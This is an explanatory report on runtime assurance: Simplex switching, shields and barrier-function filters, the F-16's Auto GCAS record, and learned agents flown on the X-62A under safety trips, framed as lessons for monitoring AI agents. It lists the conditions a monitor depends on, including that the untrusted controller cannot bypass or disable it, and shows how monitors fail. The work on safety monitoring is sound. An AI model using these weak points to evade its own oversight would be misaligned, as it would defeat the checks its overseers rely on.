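# Runtime assurance in aircraft, drones, cars and robots: its record, and what carries over to monitoring AI agents

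## How runtime assurance works and what its guarantee depends on

Runtime assurance is a method for keeping a machine safe while an untrusted controller steers it. A small, trusted program checks each command before it reaches the motors, brakes or control surfaces, and replaces or alters any command that would break a safety rule. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft, spacecraft, road vehicles, robot arms and walking robots, often under other names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, lists safety filtering, sandboxing, active safety and emergency braking among those names.

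The controllers that perform best, such as neural networks and very large programs, are often the hardest to verify, meaning to show before use that they meet their requirements. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a rate of one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, which is far more than anyone can test. With runtime assurance, engineers verify a separate program that is small enough to verify and leave the large one unverified.

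Developers now place similar checks around AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act through software tools. Whether the experience with physical machines applies to these agents depends on the assumptions behind the guarantee. The simple example of a car approaching a wall illustrates those assumptions.

### Three parts and one argument

A system with runtime assurance has three parts. The primary controller proposes commands. It is capable but untrusted, and can be a neural network, a complex program or a human. The backup controller is simple and trusted, and does one job, such as braking to a stop. The monitor reads the machine's measured state and the proposed command, and decides whether to intervene.

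The guarantee is meant to hold whatever the primary controller does, and the argument for it is inductive. Suppose the backup controller could keep the machine safe from its current state. The monitor predicts the state the proposed command would lead to and allows the command only if the backup could still keep the machine safe from there. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the machine safe. In both cases, the machine's next state is one from which the backup can keep it safe, so the same argument applies again.

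Nothing in this chain depends on how the primary controller chose its command, so excellent, broken and hostile controllers all face the same test. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller". They add that engineers can therefore change the primary controller without repeating the safety proof.

### Where the idea came from

The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) argued in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that factories needed it too. They described a plant whose line manager refused an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped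 production.

The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This did not help with upgrades, because upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, and upgrading the majority brings the system down if the new version has a bug. Simplex instead ran the new software while a trusted safety controller monitored it. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction, while members of the audience rewrote the control software and planted bugs in it. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control of the pendulum but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then examined the control problems that arise when software changes during operation, and applied the architecture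 to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in making semiconductors.

Lui Sha turned the design into a general argument in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which questioned whether building a system from diverse programs makes it robust. Foo's seminar slides on the article, which have the same title, present the model behind the argument. Reliability falls with complexity C and rises with development effort E, as R = e^(−C/E) when the remaining constants equal one. A program of complexity 1 that took 3 units of effort has a reliability of 0.72. If three independent teams split the same effort and their programs vote, the reliability drops to 0.31, because each program alone reaches only 0.37. The single program is more reliable over most of the range of effort, though a very large effort reverses the order. Sha proposed securing the critical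 functions with a simple core, which leaves little room for error.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as a simple example of runtime assurance. Suppose engineers can prove that bubble sort, which is slow, is correct, but cannot prove the same of a faster, more complicated program. The system runs the fast program under a timer, lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete any, and checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the fast program is late or its output is out of order, the system sorts the items with bubble sort instead.

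Unlike the order of a sorted list, the correctness of a steering command often can't be checked. Sha argued that it is enough to check whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command is executed. The system blocks commands that fail this check and runs all others, even though they may not be correct. Sha's example from service is the Boeing 777, whose new, optimised control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle.

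### The allowed set and the safe set

The monitor's test requires an exact definition of the states from which rescue is possible. For the car, a state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, which here means the car has not hit the wall. The safe set is the smaller set of allowed states from which the machine can keep the rule forever, given its physical limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It is in the allowed set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

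A car moving at v metres per second that can brake at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If a wall is d metres ahead, the safe set consists of the states in which d − v²/(2b) is zero or more. At 20 m/s, with brakes that give 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 m, so the car is inside the safe set at 26 m from the wall and outside it at 24 m.

The safe set is useful because it is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts in the set stays in it. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the wall, so the margin between them never gets smaller. The allowed set lacks this property, because a car 10 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s will leave the set even under full braking. A monitor that intervenes only at the edge of the allowed set is therefore too late.

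For a car, one formula describes the safe set. For machines with many state variables, computing the safe set is often intractable, and the methods that work tend to return a set much smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates, at each step, the path the machine would follow under the backup controller. The monitor checks that this path stays in the allowed set and ends in a state that engineers already know is safe, such as a standstill. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

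### Three designs applied to the same car

The Simplex architecture works by switching control to a backup. In the version defined in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), the monitor makes the switch when the machine could leave the safe region within the next update period.

The car keeps moving during that period. Suppose that checking the command and applying the brakes take 0.3 s. At a constant 20 m/s the car covers 6 m in that time, so the switch has to come at 31 m instead of 25 m. This figure assumes that the primary controller holds the speed steady. If it accelerates the car at 3 m/s² during those 0.3 s, the car needs 33.4 m. A guarantee that covers every primary controller has to allow for the worst command that can take effect before the brakes do.

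Suppose the road is wet and the brakes give only 5 m/s². The monitor's calculation still uses 8 m/s², so it switches 31 m from the wall, as designed. The car covers 6 m before braking begins. Over the remaining 25 m its speed falls from 20 m/s to √(400 − 2·5·25) = √150, and it hits the wall at about 12 m/s. The software did not malfunction, but the car needed 46 m to stop (6 m for the delay and 40 m for braking) and had only 31 m.

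A shield serves as the monitor for an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions, usually one that learns by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before learning starts, using a safety rule and a coarse model of the agent's surroundings with finitely many states. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It can concern single moments (a tank always holds at least one litre) or stretches of time (a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds).

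The computation treats the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings, which the agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm removes the unsafe states, then repeatedly removes every state from which the surroundings can force play into a removed state, until no more qualify. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set in discrete form. The shield permits an action only if play stays in that region whatever the surroundings do.

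In this example, the car has three actions, each lasting one second: accelerate at 4 m/s², hold speed, or brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, holding speed uses 20 m and the car then needs 25 m to stop, so the shield permits it only with at least 45 m available. Accelerating uses 22 m and brings the car to 24 m/s, from which it needs another 36 m to stop, so accelerating requires at least 58 m. Between 25 m and 45 m, the shield permits only braking. The shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by correcting the choice only if it is unsafe. Because the coarse model treats many real situations as one state, Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative. If failure is unavoidable in one of those situations, the model must count the whole state as unsafe.

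A barrier-function filter changes each command as little as possible. The designer picks a safety function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the command u closest to the desired command, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that sets how early the filter begins to act. The condition limits how fast h can fall, and the limit is proportional to h, so h can fall quickly deep inside the safe set but cannot fall at all at the edge, where h = 0. This keeps h at or above the exponential curve h(0)·e^(−αt), so it cannot drop below zero.

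For the car, take h = d − v²/(2·8) and α = 1 per second, and let u be the acceleration, negative when the car brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/8. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ 8(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall, h is 20 and the limit on u is zero: the filter forbids acceleration but lets the car hold its speed. At 35 m, h is 10 and the filter demands 4 m/s² of braking. At 25 m, h is zero and the filter demands the full 8 m/s². (Each figure is for a car that is still doing 20 m/s. A car under the filter would have begun to slow down at 45 m.)

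Whether the filter works depends on the choice of h. If the designer had used the plain distance d, its rate of change would be −v regardless of the pedals, so the condition would not include the command and the filter could not use it to choose one. With h as above, full braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a permissible command. Finding such a function for a more complicated machine is hard. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that limited inputs or conflicting constraints can leave a filter with no permissible command.

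The sources disagree about how smoothly filters act. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them as a remedy for chatter, the rapid flipping between two controllers that a plain switch can produce at the boundary. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a fault of filters. The car example suggests that smoothness depends largely on α. With α = 1, a half-metre error in the measured distance moves the braking limit by 0.2 m/s². With α = 20, the same error would move the limit by 4 m/s², and the filter would act much like a switch, not intervening until 26 m and then requiring full braking at 25 m.

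Intervening gradually does not make up for a wrong model either. On the wet road, a car at 20 m/s must brake as hard as it can from 40 m away to stop in time. At that point the filter, which assumes dry-road braking, commands only 2 m/s².

### The six conditions

The car hit the wall even though the proof contains no error, because the wet road violated one of the proof's assumptions. Asking what else could have gone wrong in this example gives six conditions that any such guarantee depends on.

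| Condition | What has to hold | How it can fail for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule | The rule covers the harm that people want to prevent. | A rule about the wall does nothing for a pedestrian in front of it. |
| True state | The measured state is close enough to the real one. | The sensor reads 31 m when the wall is 28 m away, and the car hits it at about 7 m/s. |
| Sound model | The machine responds to commands as the model predicts. | The brakes are wet and give 5 m/s², not 8 m/s². |
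| Timely action | Checking, switching and actuation finish while rescue is still possible. | Each further 0.1 s of delay costs 2 m. |
| Safe fallback | The backup controller brings the machine to a state in which it can remain without harm. | The car stops short of the wall, but on a railway crossing. |
| No bypass | Every command passes the monitor, and the primary controller cannot disable the monitor or the backup. | The primary controller has a second connection to the throttle. |

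Sha's 2008 paper lists three properties that engineers must verify: the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly under the faults that the designers assumed. These correspond to no bypass, timely action and a large part of safe fallback. All three are properties of software that engineers can check in a laboratory. The rule, the measured state and the model connect the software to the outside world, and a proof about the software must assume they are correct.

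The rule is often the hardest part to get right. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of writing specifications for autonomous systems as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck". A rule that works on its own can also fail when combined with others. For example, if a drone is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, a system that handles the most serious danger first may avoid the ground by climbing over the boundary.

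The tutorial recommends a separate check of the monitor's state measurements for missing signals, stale readings and values outside a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor more easily than one whose readings are slightly wrong.

Models are never exact, and Hobbs and colleagues say that a significant deviation between the model and the real system makes the guarantee invalid. Designers usually deal with this by giving the model a bounded uncertainty and proving safety for the worst case within the bounds. This makes the design more cautious. A designer who allows for braking anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s² has to switch at 46 m, which is 15 m earlier than necessary on a dry road. Damage is a further difficulty because it changes the machine itself. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may not work after a physical failure, since its designers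 proved it for the undamaged system.

The timing condition has to hold in the worst case, which can be much slower than the average. In tests by Jäger and colleagues on a path-following robot, deciding whether to switch took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case was nearly 150 times the average, so a designer who allowed ten times the average would have allowed too little time. Even the worst case fit within a tenth of the robot's control period, so the condition held.

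The fallback state, the condition in which the backup controller leaves the system, depends on the machine. A car or a hovering drone can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft may have to circle in clear air, and a spacecraft may move to an orbit that keeps it away from other craft. Reaching the fallback state can also depend on other parts of the system. Phan and colleagues describe a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, its backup planner sends it back to the last power station. The threshold for turning back is based on the return trip using no more energy than the trip out. Only the backup navigation controller guarantees that, so it has to take over at the same time as the backup planner.

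The 1995 report by Sha and colleagues described a system designed to prevent untrusted programs from bypassing the safety controller. All communication between a subsystem's untrusted programs and anything outside the subsystem went through the safety controller. Untrusted programs normally had their own memory, and the safety controller could have priority on the processor so that a runaway program could not deprive it of computing time.

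### After the override

Backup controllers differ in what they do once the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and hand control back as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task in place of the primary controller, usually with lower performance. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system is a recovery controller, while the 747 control laws in the Boeing 777 are closer to a reversionary one. A reversionary controller must be able to do everything the rest of the trip requires, whereas a recovery controller needs one or a few manoeuvres.

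A system that hands control back also needs a rule for when to do so. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the monitor no longer detects a violation, which risks another override an instant later. A latched design waits for a separate condition, such as a set time passing or a human looking at the problem.

A monitor can meet all six conditions and still interfere too often. One that brakes the car 200 m from the wall, for example, can make the car useless. An override when no harm was coming is called an unneeded intervention. Designers trade unneeded interventions against missed dangers, and the right balance depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast collision avoidance in fighter aircraft, where an unneeded manoeuvre interrupts the mission, with lift doors, where missing a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening for nobody.

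### When runtime assurance is the wrong tool

In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance adds cost, complexity and testing, introduces components that can fail, and gives attackers more to target. They therefore advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the primary controller by ordinary testing or exhaustive analysis. They also consider it a possibly needless complication where neither safety nor the mission is at stake. That leaves critical systems whose job only a complex or learned controller can do, when nobody can certify that controller by conventional means.

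Someone still has to check the monitor. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need checking too, so advocates of Simplex keep the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify directly.

Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantee holds for any primary controller, but it depends on the six conditions, each of which fails some of the time. For example, if the monitor misses one dangerous command in a thousand and the primary controller issues such a command once in a thousand hours, harm occurs about once in a million hours. If the controller issues such a command every hour, harm occurs about once in a thousand hours. Both figures assume that the monitor's misses are independent of the primary controller's errors, which would not be true if a faulty sensor fed them both.

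## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it over nearly three decades, and the Air Force has used it on the F-16 since late 2014.

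The system addresses controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), a reprint of an Air Force news story, reports 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses to these accidents, while the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them. Both attribute 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents.

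Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A warning does little for an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may pull the wrong way. Warnings also tend to go off when nothing is wrong, as *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out, and pilots then trust them less.

### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto GCAS needs no new sensors. It gets the aircraft's position and motion from existing navigation equipment and the height of the ground from a stored digital map. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a flight-test briefing by NASA's project manager, describes the steps that follow.

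The software first scans the part of the map that the aircraft could soon reach. It groups the terrain heights there by distance and keeps only the highest point in each distance band, producing a single terrain profile. This is cautious, because it treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were straight ahead.

The software then simulates a recovery from the aircraft's current state. In the simulation, the autopilot takes effect after a delay, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's mass, the equipment it carries and the available thrust.

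The system does nothing as long as the simulated recovery clears the terrain profile. If the simulated path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery, provided the system's checks on its own data find no fault. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

This is a Simplex architecture with the human pilot as the primary controller, the prediction software as the monitor and the autopilot as the backup controller. The monitor has to predict whether the autopilot could still save the aircraft, but it does not have to infer what the pilot intends.

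The design departs from the textbook only on the no-bypass condition, which does not hold against the primary controller, the pilot. Pilots can end a recovery at any time and can switch the whole system off. The designers could accept this because they were protecting pilots who had passed out or lost their bearings, and who therefore had no wish to defeat the system. A disoriented pilot can also start the automatic recovery by hand, using a separate control.

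### Two blackouts

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot from an allied air force was training over Arizona in an F-16, with an instructor in a second F-16. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. The instructor radioed three times for him to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, shouting the last time. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

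The student, whose call sign is Ocho, later described the event to the squadron that had tested the system. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* quotes him as remembering nothing between starting the turn and hearing his instructor say "recover". He saw the ground coming and pulled up, but the automatic recovery had already begun. In Lockheed Martin's account, he added to the pull that the autopilot had started.

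Two years later, on 4 April 2018, a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, blacked out during a practice display in Nevada. His aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. According to the Air Force accident report, he pulled 8.56 g at the top of a descending half-loop and stopped moving the controls one second later. The aircraft was then about 3,500 feet above the ground, pointing 68 degrees below the horizon and descending at 38,500 feet per minute. About five seconds later, at 406 feet, he began to pull back on the stick, and he hit the ground a second after that.

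According to the report, recovery was impossible at that dive angle below 2,300 feet. At about 640 feet per second, the aircraft passed that height roughly two seconds after the pilot lost control, so an automatic pull-up would have had to start within that time. The pilot woke about three seconds too late. A computer that continuously repeats its prediction could feasibly have started the pull-up in time, though the figures don't prove that Auto GCAS would have succeeded.

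The Air Force confirmed to the trade publication FlightGlobal that the team's jets lacked the system, and said the upgrade was due in November 2018, after the display season. A pilots' forum thread, *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash* (2018), quotes the statement.

### Why the system waits until the last moment

Skoog's briefing ranks three design criteria. First, the system must do no harm, which means taking over only when it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Second, it must leave pilots free to carry out their missions, and third, it must prevent collisions.

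That order looks strange for a safety device, but it follows from the off switch. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets as part of the job, and a system that interrupted them would soon be off. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise gives the prevention of nuisances a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. (Designers of emergency braking for cars face a similar problem with unneeded braking.)

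The developers needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start for pilots not to object to it. Lyons and colleagues describe how test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The team used these runs to derive a "nuisance budget", the interval between the moment when a pilot would no longer object to a recovery and the last moment when the hardest possible pull would clear the ground. An automatic recovery has to start within that interval.

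Earlier projects had measured the margin as a height above the ground, but a height that is comfortable in a shallow descent can be fatal in a steep dive. A margin in seconds means much the same in both. Lyons and colleagues report that one equation could approximate the pilots' limit, and that the limit in seconds was the same for all aircraft, because the recovery manoeuvre already accounts for the differences between them.

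The same researchers interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that the absence of false alarms did most to earn their trust. The pilots also liked a display on which two arrows move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training. These findings explain why a pilot might leave the system on, but they don't measure how many do. The interviewees were test pilots who knew the system well, and Skoog, who had managed the project, co-wrote the study.

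Delaying the recovery leaves less room for error. In the 2009 test plan, crews began each series of dives with at least 4 seconds between the automatic recovery and the last moment it could still succeed. They then worked down through 3 and 2 seconds and never went below 1.5. At the Thunderbird's rate of descent, 1.5 seconds is about 960 feet. Errors in the map, the measured position and the autopilot's flying all reduce that margin, so the testers set out to measure each one. A recovery that starts so late also leaves no time for a second attempt.

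Under the do-no-harm rule, the system should not intervene if the data fail the integrity checks, even though the aircraft may be about to crash. The designers accepted some missed rescues in exchange for fewer wrong manoeuvres near the ground.

### Counting the saves

The most recent dated count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Tal Galaor, the head of its Israeli division, said in a conference speech that the system had saved at least 13 airmen and 12 F-16s, and announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it. NEWSru.co.il reported the speech on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*. The highest count from a government body is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, given without a date in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

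The published figures look like one running total at different times. In August 2016, Thuloweit reported that the system had saved four pilots. A later Lockheed Martin post, which Defence Blog reproduced, gave 10 pilots and 9 aircraft. AFRL's count reached 11 pilots and 10 aircraft with a save in July 2020, and later 12 and 11. Lockheed Martin's own page lists 13 and 12. The constant difference of one suggests that the saves include a single two-seat aircraft. The text on Lockheed Martin's page dates from about 2019 and still describes the F-35's first use of the system as a future event, so the company has evidently updated only the count. Galaor's figure matches the one on that page and may not be new either.

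Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk. After 12 years, it has saved 12 aircraft and 13 people.

The second comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the count of saves includes everyone on board, while the forecast seems to allow for some pilots surviving by ejecting. The forecast was 10 people for 14 aircraft, a ratio of 0.71, which is the same as in the crashes of 1992 to 2004, when there were 24 deaths for 34 aircraft. At that ratio, saving 12 aircraft would have prevented eight or nine deaths.

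Skoog's briefing contains a much larger forecast of 81 aircraft and 62 lives, but that forecast also covers the F-22 and F-35, so it can't serve as a test of the F-16's record.

Each save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would have crashed without the system, which nobody can observe. Auto GCAS acts so late that the pilot has very little time left to begin an equally good recovery, so this judgement is stronger than it would be for a system that intervened earlier. Some doubt remains in Ocho's case because he woke and pulled during the manoeuvre. However, the Thunderbird pilot also woke and pulled, but he had lost a few seconds and could not recover in time.

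The total number of saves is harder to interpret than the individual cases. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively, or use the arrows on the display to fly closer to the ground. Some saves would then be from dangers that pilots got into because they trusted the system. As a rough check, the old crash rate was about 2.6 a year, and there are about one save a year. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because fleet size, flying hours and training all change over time.

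A count of successes also leaves out failures. AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98 percent as a design goal, measured against past accidents. Even if the system had succeeded in all of 12 real emergencies, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is above 78 percent. Showing a rate above 98 percent with the same confidence would take 149 successes in a row. The evidence for high reliability comes mostly from testing, which included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries by 2010, but those recoveries were from staged dives with alert crews.

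Comparing crashes per flight hour in aircraft with and without the system would give better evidence. The Air Force fitted the system to its F-16s in stages, which makes such a comparison possible, though imperfect, since older aircraft may fly different missions. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, says that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the newer Block 40 and 50 aircraft. The comparison could test his claim.

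### Aircraft outside its protection

The system did not prevent the Thunderbird crash because it had not been installed on the aircraft. In 2012 the Air Force expected to have it on all its Block 40, 42, 50 and 52 F-16s, about 640 aircraft, by spring 2014. The Thunderbirds flew Block 52s, but their aircraft still lacked it in spring 2018.

The analogue flight-control computers in older F-16s cannot run the software, so Taiwan has to replace them with part-digital ones first. One of its upgraded F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, before the work was done. Whether the system would have saved the aircraft depends on why it crashed. After the crash, Taiwan's air force wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster progress, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報). The United States released new flight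 software for testing in July, but completion has slipped from 2026 to the end of 2028.

Having Auto GCAS on board is also not enough, because the system needs position data to locate the aircraft on its map. In December 2023 an F-16 flying from Kunsan in South Korea lost its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit, and the backup failed too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the aircraft crashed in poor weather after the pilot ejected. Whether or not Auto GCAS was working on that flight, such a failure removes the position data it needs. A pilot in cloud can lose the same information at the same time, which is when the pilot most needs help.

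### Why the method suited the problem

Auto GCAS had a task unusually well suited to runtime assurance. It enforces one rule, against hitting the ground, which a pilot almost never wants to break. The ground does not move, so surveyors can map it years in advance. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls. A computer already sits between the stick and the control surfaces, so the developers could add the backup controller largely as software. A recovery is nearly always available because the sky above an aircraft is usually empty. The autopilot needs only one manoeuvre, after which a pilot who has recovered can continue the flight.

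Mid-air collisions are harder to prevent than ground collisions because other aircraft move and no map can show where they are. AFRL puts mid-air collisions at about 24 percent of F-16 losses, and Auto GCAS does not prevent them. AFRL built a system that also avoids other aircraft and flight-tested it successfully in 2017. It used the same aircraft and the same idea of a last-moment manoeuvre, but the aircraft also had to transmit their positions to one another over a fast, encrypted data link. The link used in the tests was unsuitable for service, and AFRL names the lack of a replacement as the one technical gap that kept the system out of use.

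## Neural networks flown and taxied under a safety layer

Auto GCAS guards an aircraft against the lapses of trained pilots. Runtime assurance could also guard it against software that nobody can verify, such as a neural network. Since 2020, engineers have tried this with networks that taxied an aircraft, avoided other traffic and flew a fighter in mock combat.

### An F-16 flown by learned agents

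The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022 it began carrying machine-learned agents from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Developers had trained these agents for dogfighting, or combat between aircraft within sight of each other.

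The programme's agents had already beaten a human F-16 pilot in a simulator, but according to Defense News, developers had not yet trained them to respect the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft or the rules that pilots follow in combat training. The agents had to respect both when flying against a live opponent. Training makes a dangerous command less likely but cannot block one, so the X-62A had two further layers of protection.

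The first layer was a system of automatic "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things look bad at first and then slowly get better. Engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but did not change the safety trips. The other layer was the safety pilots, who could disengage the agent with a switch.

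In December 2022, agents from four developers flew against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, says the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not describe the differences. Such differences can make an agent fly worse, but they should not weaken the safety trips, which did not depend on the simulator used to train the agent.

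In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, starting with defensive manoeuvres, moving on to offensive ones and finishing with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant (DefenseScoop, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who first noticed a problem at that distance would have had almost no time to act, which is a good reason to build up to such passes gradually.

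Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. Developers sometimes loaded new agent software while the aircraft was in the air. Few test programmes could change a controller this quickly if every change required a new safety case.

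Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but this doesn't show how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. The sample is also small, so even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13 percent of flights at 95 percent confidence.

The flights better support Gray's narrower claim to The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normally flying an F-16. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. Officials declined to say how often the agent won. The flights are not evidence that the aircraft would be safe without a crew, because a safety trip ends by giving control to a human, who is part of the backup controller.

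The tests also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since begun testing with real sensors. In 2026 the aircraft carried an infrared sensor and made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

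### Blending commands instead of switching

A safety trip takes the aircraft away from the agent completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler method that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, is related to the barrier-function filter. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and works out the smallest margin h that the manoeuvre would leave to any limit. It then blends two commands:

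command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The positive number β sets how close to a limit the backup begins to have a noticeable effect. With β = 1, the backup's share of the command is 5 percent at h = 3, 37 percent at h = 1 and 100 percent at h = 0. Guardrails does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, unlike an ordinary barrier-function filter.

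In five flights, a human pilot tried to push the aircraft past limits on altitude, g-force and position, sometimes several at once. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude and position limits but let it exceed the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because it capped only the g-force that it commanded. The simplified model left out any overshoot of that command, but the real aircraft did overshoot it. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes, and say that a safety margin or a better model would remove the overshoot.

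The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Blending therefore does not always prevent chatter. The designers could have reduced the motion by giving the backup more authority near the limits, but they chose to leave the pilot more control.

No neural network flew under Guardrails in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a filter with a neural network, but only in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A. The result with a hostile human should in theory carry over to a network, since the proof does not depend on who issues the commands. But a network might change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick, which could make a simplified model of the aircraft's response less accurate.

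### A taxiing network and its monitors

The X-62A's instruments measure g-force and altitude directly. A network that interprets camera images is harder to monitor, because its mistakes may not show up in any measurement. Boeing built an experimental network of this kind to steer an aircraft along a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing.

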